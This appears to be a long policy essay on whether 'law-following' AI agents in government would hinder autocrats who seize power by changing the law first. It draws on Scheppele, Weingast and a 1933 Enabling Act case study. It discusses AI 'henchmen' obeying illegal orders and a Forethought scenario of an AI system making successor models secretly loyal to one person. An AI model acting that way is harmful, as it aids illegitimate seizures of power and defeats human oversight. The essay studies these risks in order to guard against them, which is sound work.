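# How much law-following AI raises the cost of an autocratic takeover

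## Law-following AI and takeovers carried out by changing the law

Law-following AI is a proposal for how companies should build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone. A law-following agent does what its user wants, except that it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) made the full case for the idea in the Fordham Law Review, three years after Cullen O'Keefe had sketched it in a series of online posts. O'Keefe and his colleagues worry most about AI agents in government. If AI agents come to do much of the work that soldiers, police officers and civil servants do now, a leader who wants to seize power illegally will need the agents' help, and the proposal is meant to ensure that they refuse.

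Some leaders dismantle a democracy while breaking few laws, because they change the laws first. Law-following AI agents might do little to hinder such leaders.

### What a law-following agent is

O'Keefe and his co-authors define an "agent" as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. They concede that this is too strict for a statute, since a system that could do most of those tasks would raise nearly all the same problems. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) uses a looser description, which covers systems that plan for themselves and act directly in virtual or physical settings. The looser description is enough for thinking about takeovers, because an agent need not match an expert at everything to search tax records, prepare a warrant, steer a drone or pass an order down a chain of command.

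In the law of agency, an agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to its principal's instructions. This definition doesn't specify what the agent does when an instruction is illegal, so the developer has to decide.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could lead to the loss of the whole shipment. A henchman may therefore obey many laws much of the time, but only because the likely penalties outweigh the gains. It loses that reason to obey when nobody is likely to find out or when its principal is immune from prosecution. A law-following agent would still obey in those cases, because it treats the prohibition itself as sufficient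 reason.

A developer could instead bind the agent to moral values. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, call this value-alignment. Such an agent might refuse a legal order because it is cruel or unfair. But people may object to whose values it applies. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator, tuned to show a variety of people, produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and many critics concluded that Google's staff had built their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as the main constraint beyond the principal's wishes, partly because lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law and courts exist to settle disputes about what it means, while ethics has no equivalent of either.

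Their other reason is legitimacy. They argue that in a republic, no other single source of values has a better claim than the law to speak for the public. They quote Justice Neil Gorsuch on how the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature between bodies with different electorates so that any new law would, in effect, need the consent of a supermajority, well over half of representatives. This argument depends partly on the law being hard to change, so it is weaker in a country where one party can change the law alone.

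None of the authors thinks that obeying the law makes an agent good. The article acknowledges in a footnote that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes compels immoral ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey O'Keefe co-wrote, describes compliance with law as a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour.

### Why government is the central case

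When a private company's agent breaks the law, the victim can usually sue someone. That remedy is much weaker against a government, because immunity rules shield the state and many of its officials, and public money often pays whatever damages a court awards. Officials are restrained largely by the prospect of personal punishment and by whatever respect they have for the law. Neither restrains an AI henchman. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, and that an agent trained for loyalty might treat disloyalty as worse than any legal sanction.

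The Fordham article illustrates this with a scenario that Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised in her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on presidential immunity. A president orders SEAL Team Six, a US Navy special operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not a court could convict the president, the soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and they face prosecution if they obey. The article moves the scene to 2032 and replaces the soldiers with "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that specialises in dangerous computer operations. President Palmer, who is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls, secretly orders the team to kill him. If the agents are henchmen, meaning that they obey even illegal orders, Palmer no longer needs soldiers who might refuse.

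The same reasoning applies to a whole state. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the people who staff the army, the police, the other security forces and the bureaucracy, and some of them will refuse. In an economy that depends on millions of people turning up for work, resistance by ordinary workers can also make a coup less worthwhile. O'Keefe and colleagues call this reliance on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, and they expect AI henchmen to weaken it badly. It is hard to dispute that AI henchmen would weaken it to some degree, since a leader who needs fewer willing people has fewer to persuade. But they argue from the structure of government rather than from a count of takeovers that refusal has stopped, so the size of the safeguard is uncertain.

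O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose a kind of background check for AI agents. Before putting an agent into a sensitive post, an agency would have to show that the agent reliably follows the law. US law similarly keeps most people with felony convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces, on the theory that lawbreakers should not hold that kind of power. They suggest that Congress make this showing a condition of funding for such agents. They doubt that a simpler ban on AI agents in government would last, since the efficiency gains are large and rival states may not hold back.

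### Autocratic legalism

The discussion so far assumes a leader who gives illegal orders, but the leaders described in Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) mostly don't need to. They win real elections, then use their mandate, along with legal and constitutional change, to remove the checks on executive power. The political scientist Javier Corrales had coined the term "autocratic legalism" in 2015 to describe the "use, abuse and non-use" of law in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, who got new laws passed, bent the meaning of existing ones, and left others unenforced when they stood in his way. Scheppele emphasizes new law. The difference matters because a law-following AI could refuse to go along with a distorted reading of a law or a convenient failure to enforce it, but would have no legal grounds to object to a properly enacted statute.

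Scheppele's argument depends on a distinction between legalism and constitutionalism. Under legalism, a law is valid if the right body passed it by the right procedure, whatever it contains. Constitutionalism, in the liberal sense she defends, also requires that the law's content respect rights and keep power limited and removable. Legalistic autocrats follow the procedures but pass laws that violate these further requirements. Often they rewrite the constitution itself to allow what it used to forbid.

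Chávez, whose new party had little control over the other branches of government, called an assembly in his first term to write a new constitution. He designed the election rules for it, and his side won 95 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the vote. The assembly then strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took longer in Turkey, amending the constitution through a series of referendums. The 2017 referendum, which passed by 51 percent to 49, abolished the office of prime minister and gave all executive power to the president. Scheppele's model case is Hungary after 2010, where one party had enough seats to amend the constitution alone.

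Such changes are hard to recognise while they are happening. People have learned to watch for tanks, mass arrests and a state of emergency, and Scheppele argues that the new autocrats deliberately avoid all of these. "Instead they come to power with a phalanx of lawyers," she writes. Many of the reforms can also be explained innocently. Erdoğan enlarged Turkey's constitutional court and filled it with judges of his choosing, but at the same time he gave it many more cases to hear, and critics could not agree whether he was packing the court or helping it handle the extra work. Other measures copy a rule from a respectable democracy but leave out whatever made the rule safe there.

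Much of the pressure on opponents requires no new law. Scheppele lists critics who lose their jobs, tenants whom officials evict over small technical violations, and newspapers that lose their advertising until a friend of the government buys them. Few courts would call any of this a violation of rights. A law-following agent might process such an eviction because the tenant did commit a violation. But it could still block some selective enforcement. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of tax agents who choose whom to audit by political allegiance. This would violate the First Amendment in the United States, so a law-following agent should refuse to select people on that basis. How much the agent could block would depend on how far a country's law already forbids selective enforcement, and on whether the agent could detect the motive behind an order that looks routine.

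Scheppele acknowledges that some of these leaders fail. Rafael Correa of Ecuador wrote himself a new constitution, failed to extend his term, and left office after an election, though his successor was a protégé. She also thinks a healthy constitutional order is hard to bring down this way, and that the leaders who manage it usually find the system already weakened. She chose her cases because they show the pattern, and most were unfinished when she wrote. *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* (De Sa e Silva, 2023) describes a later project that set out to test the idea's main assumptions in Brazil, India and South Africa. Still, for judging law-following AI, it is enough that the method has worked more than once.

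### The objection

An AI agent that obeys whatever law is in force obstructs a leader only until the law changes.

Suppose a president wants to freeze the bank accounts of the main opposition party. On Monday she gives the order to the AI agents that run the treasury's enforcement office. The agents refuse because the statute requires a warrant and no judge has issued one. On Tuesday her party introduces a bill that removes the warrant requirement for organisations under investigation. The legislature passes it on Thursday under an urgent procedure, and it takes effect on Friday. The president then repeats her order. The accounts and her motive are the same as on Monday, but the agents comply because the law no longer requires a warrant.

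Law-following AI systems that obeyed the changed laws would be working as designed. Kolt and colleagues argue that one advantage of aligning AI to law is that the target updates "automatically" when a legislature amends or repeals a rule, so the public can steer AI systems through its institutions. They want developers to be able to add constraints quickly when the law tightens and remove them quickly when it loosens. That seems right for ordinary legislation, but it also lets a leader who controls the legislature steer AI systems by changing the law. Their survey lists people exploiting AI to "unlawfully subvert democratic institutions" among the threats that legal alignment could reduce. The word "unlawfully" excludes most of what Scheppele describes, because it is done through legal means.

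The example makes the president's task too easy in one respect. Many constitutions protect political parties, and O'Keefe and colleagues rank constitutional law among the rules that matter most for an agent to follow. Agents that judged the new statute unconstitutional might still refuse on Friday. The president would then have to amend the constitution or change who interprets it, and the second may be easier. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent settle doubtful legal questions by predicting how a court would rule, and they would forbid it to factor in the chance of bribing or intimidating the judge. But a president could fill the court with loyal judges through valid appointments, and a prediction that followed this rule would then favour her. They also leave open what an agent in the executive branch should do when the president issues a binding interpretation of the law that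 the agent thinks is wrong.

On Friday morning, after the order has become lawful, a human treasury official could still resign, leak it to a newspaper, or work very slowly. People sometimes refuse lawful orders because they find them wrong, but a loyal agent constrained only by the law has no such ground for refusing. Law-following agents are therefore plainly safer than henchmen, but not plainly safer than the people they would replace. They may well be more reliable than a frightened or ambitious official on Monday, while the order is still illegal, but they may be less reliable once the law has changed.

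One response is to give the agent a moral minimum in addition to a duty to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out agents that reason about ethics, and Kolt and colleagues state that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are much less sure about laws that are merely unfair, because an agent that picks which laws to obey also erodes the rule of law. They suggest that international human rights law could serve as a backstop. It would catch atrocities but much less of autocratic legalism, such as a bill that lowers the retirement age for judges, because according to Scheppele the new autocrats have learned to avoid exactly the violations that human rights treaties name.

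The objection shows that a legal route exists, but not that it is easy. The president in the example needed a majority, a bill that anyone could read, and four days, and a leader in a real country may need much more. Defenders of law-following AI can reply that these delays, disclosures and negotiations give opponents a warning and a chance to act, which a secret order to obedient machines would not. The strength of this reply depends on how much harder a takeover becomes when AI agents close the illegal route and leave the legal one open.

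## Why having to change the law first could cost an autocrat

The defenders reply that having to change the law first hinders a leader in three ways. It causes delay, because legislatures and courts take time. It makes the plan visible to opponents, who can read a bill before it passes. It also requires legislators, judges and sometimes voters to agree, and some of them may refuse.

### Who makes the reply

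O'Keefe and colleagues do not make this argument outright. Their article ends with ten questions for further research, and none of them covers what happens when a leader gets the law changed first. The problem is also missing from Lawfare's list of the main themes of the 2025 workshop, although more than forty scholars attended and many of the discussions looked for weaknesses in the idea of law-following AI. The argument given here is therefore reconstructed from published work that was written to support other points.

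The need to build a coalition is the easiest burden to identify. Justice Gorsuch remarked on supermajorities, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that American laws must also survive judicial review. The Lawfare proceedings list "multiple independent veto points", meaning people or bodies whose refusal blocks a measure, among the tools that prevent lawless government action.

Kolt and colleagues come close to describing the visibility cost when they write that lawmaking in a democracy is open to the public, "at least in principle". Citizens can contact their legislators and comment on draft regulations, whereas AI companies choose their models' values largely in private. Kolt and colleagues also come close to the delay cost when they suggest that human laws could act as a "throttle on the speed and scale" of AI systems, which would give people time to watch and step in. They have in mind many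 AI systems interacting across an economy rather than a coup, but the same reasoning applies.

The closest match to the defenders' full reply is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. It makes nearly the same argument, but about safeguards rather than laws. The report recommends that developers adopt rules against helping with coups, including a rule that AI systems follow the law. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to power, but gives three reasons to put them in place anyway. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as oversight by other parts of government. Others become harder to remove once they work well and people understand why they exist. And a leader may never think seriously about seizing power unless an easy chance turns up.

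O'Keefe and colleagues aim only for a "minimally viable" policy, which they expect to be flawed. They hope it will prevent the worst outcomes and leave society time to fix the rest "through the normal judicial and legislative means". But in a country sliding into autocratic legalism, the leader is taking control of those means.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan expect that legislatures will have to write new laws to bind AI agents. Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, grant that law is silent on many important questions and tends to lag behind technology. Clever AI systems are likely to find these gaps. Forethought expects advanced AI to help would-be autocrats by "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards".

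A leader who finds a gap in the law doesn't need a new law, and so avoids all three costs. Forethought describes an AI company whose engineering system follows any legal instruction. Management tells the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person. If no statute forbids this, the system complies and helps prepare a coup without breaking the law.

### What the delay buys

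An ordinary bill usually goes through committees, several votes and often a second chamber before it becomes law. Constitutional amendments are slower in most countries, and may need a larger majority, a second vote after an election, or a referendum. In the meantime, opponents can sue, strike, lobby wavering legislators or unite behind one candidate for the next election. A leader can also lose the support the plan depended on because of a recession or a scandal.

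O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to keep track of changes in the law as they work, so the agents themselves would add almost nothing to the delay. The delay has to come from legislatures, courts and voters, and it may last only a few days if the constitution lets a majority pass bills by an urgent procedure.

How long the legal route takes also depends on how many laws a leader has to change. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would have AI agents obey a core set of laws rather than every law. The core would protect people's basic interests and the legal order, and would include constitutional and criminal law. A smaller core leaves the leader fewer laws to change, but it might still cause most of the delay because constitutional provisions are usually the slowest to amend.

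However, if Congress had made law-following a condition of funding, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest, a later Congress could drop the condition in a single spending bill, and the government could then buy AI henchmen. The leader would need one vote instead of a separate vote to legalise each act. Such a bill would be conspicuous, and a legislator who would readily support court reform might refuse to vote for a bill whose only effect is to let machines break the law. Forethought suggests that AI companies enforce their terms of service by technical means, which could help because the supplier would then have to give way as well.

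Delay can also work in the leader's favour. Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (2023) models democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democracy by an elected government. In the model, the incumbent takes a series of steps, each of which makes the government harder to vote out. The opposition can still win an election after the first step, so letting it pass may seem reasonable, but after several steps it may be too late. On this view, the early months of a takeover matter much more to opponents than the later ones, and a leader who starts with the electoral rules or the courts can make a long delay fairly harmless to the takeover.

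### Acting together against a bill

A published bill informs opponents and also helps them act together. Someone who strikes or protests alone risks losing their job or worse, and most people will join in only if they expect many others to do the same. A public text with a date for the vote warns everyone at the same time, and everyone knows that the others have been warned too.

The political scientist Barry Weingast built a model of this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power. The ruler can violate the rights of either group. Both groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge the ruler or accept the violation. If both challenge, the ruler loses power. If only one does, the challenge fails and that group is worse off for having tried.

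A ruler in this position can abuse one group for as long as the other stays quiet, and can share the proceeds with the quiet group to keep it that way. Citizens would do better if each group defended the other, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a violation, and people with different interests tend to disagree about that. Weingast argues that a constitution can solve this problem by stating the limits clearly enough for both groups to recognise a breach.

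One of his examples is England in the 1680s. The Crown first moved against the Whigs, with the Tories' support. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties together drove him from the throne. The settlement that followed spelled out what a king could not do, so that both parties would recognise a future breach.

This theory only partly supports the defenders. Forcing a leader to publish a bill gives opponents something to rally against. But a clear legal limit works as an alarm because crossing it is illegal, and a leader who amends the law first no longer has to cross it. Many citizens will then see the government acting within the law, so opponents have to rally people against the amendment itself. That is probably feasible when the public already treats a provision as untouchable, as it may with a ban on third terms. It is much harder with the rules for appointing judges,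 which few people could describe.

### How legality can hide intent

A bill shows what a leader wants to do, but people may still misjudge why. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg model voters who value democracy but cannot tell whether the incumbent does. The same measure, such as a reorganisation of the courts, could come from a sincere reformer or a would-be autocrat. Voters who like the incumbent's other policies have reason to give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt. If they are wrong, they may find out only after they have lost the power to remove the incumbent. Backsliding can therefore happen even where most voters would vote out a known autocrat. Survey experiments have tried to measure how many voters would do so.

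An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose citizens think there is a 20 percent chance that their new president wants to become an autocrat, and she proposes to lower the retirement age for judges. Suppose also that 90 percent of would-be autocrats and 45 percent of honest presidents would do this in her place. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then raises the probability that she wants to become an autocrat to 33 percent. If she had instead sent the police to occupy the constitutional court, which we can suppose 30 percent of would-be autocrats but only 1 percent of honest presidents would do, the probability would rise to 88 percent.

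Suspicion builds with each bill. A second bill that was as strong evidence as the first would raise the probability from 33 to 50 percent, and a third would raise it to 67 percent. A watchful public would catch on eventually. But if the first bill replaced the senior judges and the second rewrote the election law, the public would by then have fewer ways to do anything about it.

This weakens the visibility cost but doesn't remove it, because the legal route can cause less alarm than open lawbreaking and still give more warning than secret lawbreaking. Everyone can see the police at the courthouse, but an order to AI henchmen to break into the opposition's computers may leave no trace until the damage is done. Law-following agents would refuse that order. The visibility cost is therefore largest when these agents block an illegal plan that opponents would not have noticed in time.

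### Whose consent the leader needs

If law-following agents take over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who wants to use those agents has to win over legislators instead. Legislators are easier to win over than an army because most countries have only a few hundred of them, and many owe their seats to the leader's party and would lose them by rebelling. But a legislator can refuse more safely than a soldier, since voting no breaks no order and usually risks nothing worse than the end of a career.

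The burden of building a coalition varies more than the burdens of delay and visibility. A leader whose party holds the required supermajority has already done most of this work by winning the election. A leader who is twenty votes short may have to offer ministries, money or policy concessions, and may still fail. Even in a divided country, the measure isn't guaranteed to be refused. In Weingast's model, the leader needs only enough groups to pass it, and can reward them at the expense of everyone else.

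Judges are also part of the coalition, because they decide what a law-following agent must treat as the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the meaning of a rule for every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending disputes over the law that governs these agents to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the United States, an idea they take from the three-judge panels that hear certain American election cases.

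If loyalists make up 30 percent of the judges, a random panel of three has a loyal majority about 22 percent of the time, whereas a leader who could choose the judge would always get a loyal one. If loyalists make up 60 percent, the panel has a loyal majority about 65 percent of the time. So the panel protects well against a leader who has captured a few courts, but rather poorly against one who has been appointing judges for a decade.

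The weakest point may be inside the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that many legal rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The proposal leaves open whether agents would have to accept the president's own interpretation of those rules. If they did, a legal opinion from a loyal government lawyer could replace a statute. The opinion could be ready within days, would need no votes, and might stay secret, so having to change the law first would barely hinder the leader. The defenders' reply therefore depends heavily on whether agents must accept the president's interpretation.

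### An illustrative model

A small model helps to show how the costs combine. Its numbers are round assumptions, not estimates from history.

Let W be the resistance window in months. It runs from the first public step of a takeover to the point after which opponents can no longer realistically stop it. Let r be the monthly rate of successful resistance, so that over a short period the chance of stopping the takeover is r times the length of the period. If r stays constant, the takeover survives the whole window with probability exp(-rW). The chance that opponents stop it is therefore:

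1 - exp(-rW)

With r = 0.05, opponents have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in a one-month window, about 10 percent in two months, and about 45 percent in twelve. The chance grows a little more slowly than the window because each extra month matters only if opponents have not already succeeded.

The delay cost appears in the model as a larger W. The visibility cost can raise W, if the leader has to show the plan sooner, and it can raise r, if the warning helps people to organise. The coalition cost needs a term of its own. Let q be the chance that the leader never gets the necessary votes. The chance of stopping the takeover becomes:

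1 - (1 - q) exp(-rW)

If q is 30 percent, the twelve-month figure rises from 45 to about 62 percent. For a leader who already controls a disciplined supermajority, q is close to zero and the figure stays at about 45 percent.

| Route (all numbers assumed) | r | W in months | q | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal order to AI henchmen | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Fast legal route | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
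| Slow legal route | 0.05 | 12 | 0 | 45% |
| Slow legal route, votes uncertain | 0.05 | 12 | 30% | 62% |
| Slow legal route, little alarm | 0.02 | 12 | 0 | 21% |

The last row shows that if concealment makes each legal step look harmless and r falls from 0.05 to 0.02, a full year gives opponents only a 21 percent chance. The chance is the same if r is 0.05 for the first three months and 0.01 for the other nine, as might happen if the leader replaces the judges early. The chance depends on the total of r over the whole window, so a long window with little resistance can give opponents a lower chance than a short one in which people are alarmed and organised.

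The model's least realistic assumption is that r is constant. Resistance tends to succeed on particular days, such as the day of an election or a court ruling, so a window that contains an election may give it a much better chance than a longer window that doesn't. AI may also change both r and W.

### The cheapest illegal route

A leader who can choose will take the route least likely to fail. Law-following AI therefore raises the leader's risk of failure only by the difference in risk between the legal route and the least risky illegal one.

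Suppose a leader could use henchmen to seize power illegally within a month, with a 5 percent chance of being stopped. If law-following agents close that route and the legal one takes twelve months, the chance of being stopped rises to 45 percent. If the legal route takes only two months, it rises only to about 10 percent.

The gain is just as small if another illegal route stays open. If a loyal militia, or a second AI system that another supplier built without the constraint, could complete the takeover in two months, the leader would use it, and a slow legislature would make no difference. This is why O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's insistence on law-following agents throughout the coercive parts of government matters so much. One unconstrained unit may not be enough to take over a state, but Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not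 intervene.

Sometimes the gain is zero, because the leader would have chosen the legal route anyway. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* describes leaders who mostly took that route, though no law-following machines forced them to. Some of their human officials would probably have refused a plainly illegal order, and open lawbreaking would have alarmed voters and foreign governments. In the model, open lawbreaking might raise r to 0.2. A one-month illegal takeover would then fail about 18 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a slow legal takeover that causes little alarm, so breaking the law would barely improve the leader's chances.

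AI henchmen would change that calculation, because they make illegal acts easier to carry out and hide. The best argument for requiring AI to follow the law may be that it keeps illegal acts about as difficult as human staff have made them. That is much more protection than a government full of AI henchmen would offer, but it may be little more than existed under the leaders Scheppele describes.

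The model also leaves out the consequences of failure for the leader. Someone who attempts a coup and fails may go to prison. A leader who loses a vote in parliament can often bring the bill back next year, or call an election and try for a larger majority. Forethought hopes that safeguards will deter leaders from trying to seize power at all, but a leader who risks little by failing has less reason to be deterred. Being able to try repeatedly also makes the need for a coalition less of an obstacle. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of being refused, the chance of three refusals in a row would be under 3 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since many of the same legislators vote each time, and each new attempt gives opponents more time to organise.

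## Germany in 1933

Amending the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy after the First World War, required a two-thirds majority. Yet Adolf Hitler's government took only 52 days to obtain a law that let it make all other laws. President Paul von Hindenburg had lawfully appointed Hitler chancellor, at the head of a coalition between the Nazi Party and the smaller German National People's Party (the Nationalists). Day counts in this section run from that appointment.

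| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | 0 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
| 1 February | 2 | Hindenburg dissolves the Reichstag, the national parliament |
| 28 February | 29 | The Reichstag Fire Decree suspends basic rights |
| 5 March | 34 | The Nazis win 43.9 percent of the vote and the Nationalists 8 percent |
| 23 March | 52 | The Reichstag passes the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94 |
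| 7 April | 67 | A cabinet law allows the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome officials |
| 14 July | 165 | A cabinet law makes the Nazi Party the only legal party |
| 30 January 1934 | 365 | An all-Nazi Reichstag lets the cabinet write new constitutional law |
| 2 August 1934 | 549 | Hindenburg dies and Hitler adds the president's powers to his own |

An election took up most of the 52 days. Rudolf Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (1992), a collection of documents about the Enabling Act, includes the minutes of the cabinet meeting on the afternoon of Hitler's appointment. Alfred Hugenberg, the Nationalists' leader, wanted to suppress the Communist Party at once because he saw no other way to a two-thirds majority. Hitler feared that a ban would set off a general strike and preferred to seek a majority through an election first.

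Parliament caused almost no delay. The government parties introduced the Enabling Act on 21 March. Two days later the Reichstag debated it and gave it all three readings in a 95-minute evening sitting. The Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments, let it through the same night, and it took effect the next day.

Opponents had even less than seven weeks to resist. They lost the freedom to publish and assemble on day 29. According to a University of Oregon account, the state governments had given way by 10 March, day 39, to ultimatums and to intimidation by the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force. The historian Georg May, whom Morsey excerpts, argues that Hitler's rule was practically unassailable before the vote on the Enabling Act. If May is right, opponents had lost their chance to resist before the slowest legal step began.

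### A decree within a day of the fire

Article 48 of the constitution let the president act in an emergency without a vote, though he needed a minister's countersignature. If public order was seriously disturbed or endangered, he could use the army at home and suspend seven listed basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and the privacy of the post. The Reichstag could demand afterwards that he withdraw a measure.

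On the evening of 27 February an arsonist set the Reichstag building on fire. Police caught a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and historians still dispute his role. The government called the fire the start of a Communist uprising. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that took effect at once and suspended all seven rights "until further notice". It allowed arrests, searches and confiscations beyond the limits of ordinary law. Police could now hold people without a charge or a judge. The Reichstag could not demand repeal, because the old one had been dissolved and the new one did not meet until 21 March. The rights remained suspended until the end of the Third Reich, as the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, notes in its history of the period.

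Getting the Reichstag Fire Decree barely delayed Hitler, gave his opponents little warning and lost him few if any votes. Police had begun to arrest Communists on the night of the fire, before the decree was issued. Law-following agents should have refused to make arrests without a legal basis that night, but by the following evening the decree would have given them one.

Germans had seen emergency powers many times. Morsey counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923, and the title of Hitler's Enabling Act borrowed a phrase from one of those acts. From 1930 onwards, chancellors without a majority governed by presidential decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued some sixty decrees. Morsey argues that this had accustomed the public to a parliament that played little part in governing. Legislators had become used to it too, and Reinhold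 Maier, who spoke for the small liberal State Party in the debate on the Enabling Act, reminded the house that his party had repeatedly voted for enabling laws in hard times.

But decrees under Article 48 needed Hindenburg's signature, and a hostile Reichstag could have them withdrawn. The Enabling Act removed both obstacles. It let the cabinet make laws by itself for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution, and the chancellor would sign them instead of the president (*The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, in English, German History in Documents and Images).

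### The two-thirds rule

Amending the constitution required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to attend and two thirds of those attending to vote yes. The election had filled 647 seats, so 432 members had to attend, but the coalition had only 341.

This gave opponents a way to block the bill without winning a vote. If all 120 Social Democrats and 81 Communists stayed away, 446 members would remain, and 15 more absences would leave the Reichstag without a quorum. The cabinet saw this danger, and Hermann Göring, who presided over the Reichstag, suggested taking free rail passes and allowances from deputies who walked out. Later he suggested ejecting some Social Democrats from the chamber if the numbers were short. The government settled on a change to the rules of procedure, under which members absent without leave would count as present. The Social Democrats objected that this indirectly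 amended the constitution. The committee on procedure voted that it did not, and the full house adopted the change by a simple majority just before the debate on the Enabling Act.

By then the 81 Communist deputies were in jail or in hiding, and 26 Social Democrats were under arrest or had fled. The outcome therefore depended on the parties between the coalition and the left. The largest was the Catholic Centre Party, whose 72 deputies voted yes.

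The roll call shows that the arrests took away the Centre's power to block the bill. If the Centre had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did, the bill would still have passed, with 372 of the 538 votes cast when it needed 359. If the 26 missing Social Democrats had also attended and voted no, it would have needed 376 votes and failed by four. If the Communists had been there to vote no as well, it would have failed by 58.

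Even with the arrests, the Enabling Act would have fallen six votes short if the Centre and the 19 deputies of its Bavarian sister party had voted no. Two days after the vote, Karl Bachem, a veteran of the Centre, consoled himself with the thought that the act would have passed anyway, but that is true only if no other party had joined the Centre in switching to no.

### Why the Centre Party agreed

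Ludwig Kaas, the priest who led the Centre, negotiated with Hitler on 20 and 22 March. He asked for guarantees for the churches, the federal states, the civil service and judicial independence. Hitler agreed to most of these and included the promises in his speech to the Reichstag, though he added that secure tenure for judges must come with "elasticity" in their verdicts. The Centre expected a letter confirming the promises, but it never came. The day after the vote, Hitler told his cabinet that the committee he had promised to consult would meet only when the government found it useful, and would have no influence on decisions.

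The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff's *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) examines why legislators vote away their own power, using the Enabling Act vote and the French parliament's surrender to Marshal Pétain in 1940. He argues there, and again in Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, that fear does not fully explain the Centre Party's support for the Act, because the Social Democrats were in greater danger and all 94 who attended voted no. Hitler had not deceived the Centre's leaders, he argues, since they had described his aims accurately in public. They probably did not secretly sympathise with him either, since they agonised over the decision. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, told his Centre colleagues on the morning of the vote that no parliament had ever faced a more monstrous demand.

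Ermakoff himself argues that the deputies took their cue from each other. In a dangerous and uncertain situation, most members of a group don't want to be exposed alone. Some follow colleagues who have already committed themselves, while others try to guess what position the group will reach and adopt it first. Kaas told his deputies that nobody could bear the responsibility of an individual vote, so the vote had to be "depersonalized". In a trial ballot that afternoon, 57 of them supported the bill, 9 opposed it and 5 abstained, but a few hours later they all voted for it.

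This probably understates the role of fear. The Social Democrats' vote shows that people could resist the threats, but the threats may still have affected the Centre. SA and SS men stood in the chamber. Morsey reports that Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, afterwards thanked a Centre deputy for the Centre's yes vote, because otherwise "we would not have got out of there". Fear also gives people a reason to hide in a group, so the two explanations fit together.

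Ermakoff's account suggests that building a coalition can be easier than a count of votes implies. If a leader needs 72 legislators and they are determined to move together, the leader needs to win over only the few who set the direction.

The Centre's deputies also doubted that a refusal would achieve anything. Before they voted, Kaas told them that Hitler had said he would carry out his measures either way, and would govern through a state of emergency if he didn't get an enabling act. A leader who can credibly threaten to take power illegally can get legal consent more easily. If soldiers and police had been agents that refused illegal orders, the threat would have been weaker and a refusal by the Centre would have had more effect. This benefit of law-following AI is easy to miss because the agents would never have had to refuse an order. However, the state of emergency might have rested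 on Article 48, and Kaas reported that Hindenburg had accepted the government's plans. If Hindenburg had signed the decree, the agents might have considered the orders lawful.

### What opponents saw

Hitler's takeover came with an unusual amount of warning. *53 Days* (Ryback 2026) begins with his appearance before Germany's highest court in September 1930, when he explained that his party would win power by constitutional means and then remake the state. On 31 January 1933 (day 1), the Nazi Party's newspaper published an interview in which Wilhelm Frick, the new interior minister, announced an enabling act. In mid-February, the leader of the Nationalists' deputies promised that the Reichstag would go home for a year or two after the election.

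At least three politicians who voted for the Enabling Act had already understood the danger the Nazis posed. Eugen Bolz, the Centre politician who headed the government of Württemberg, warned on 12 February that the Nazis wanted a state that could do anything, in which the individual meant nothing. Kaas said in early March that his party would never tolerate one party's monopoly over Germany. Theodor Heuss of the State Party had published a book in 1932 about the threat from Nazism, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*.

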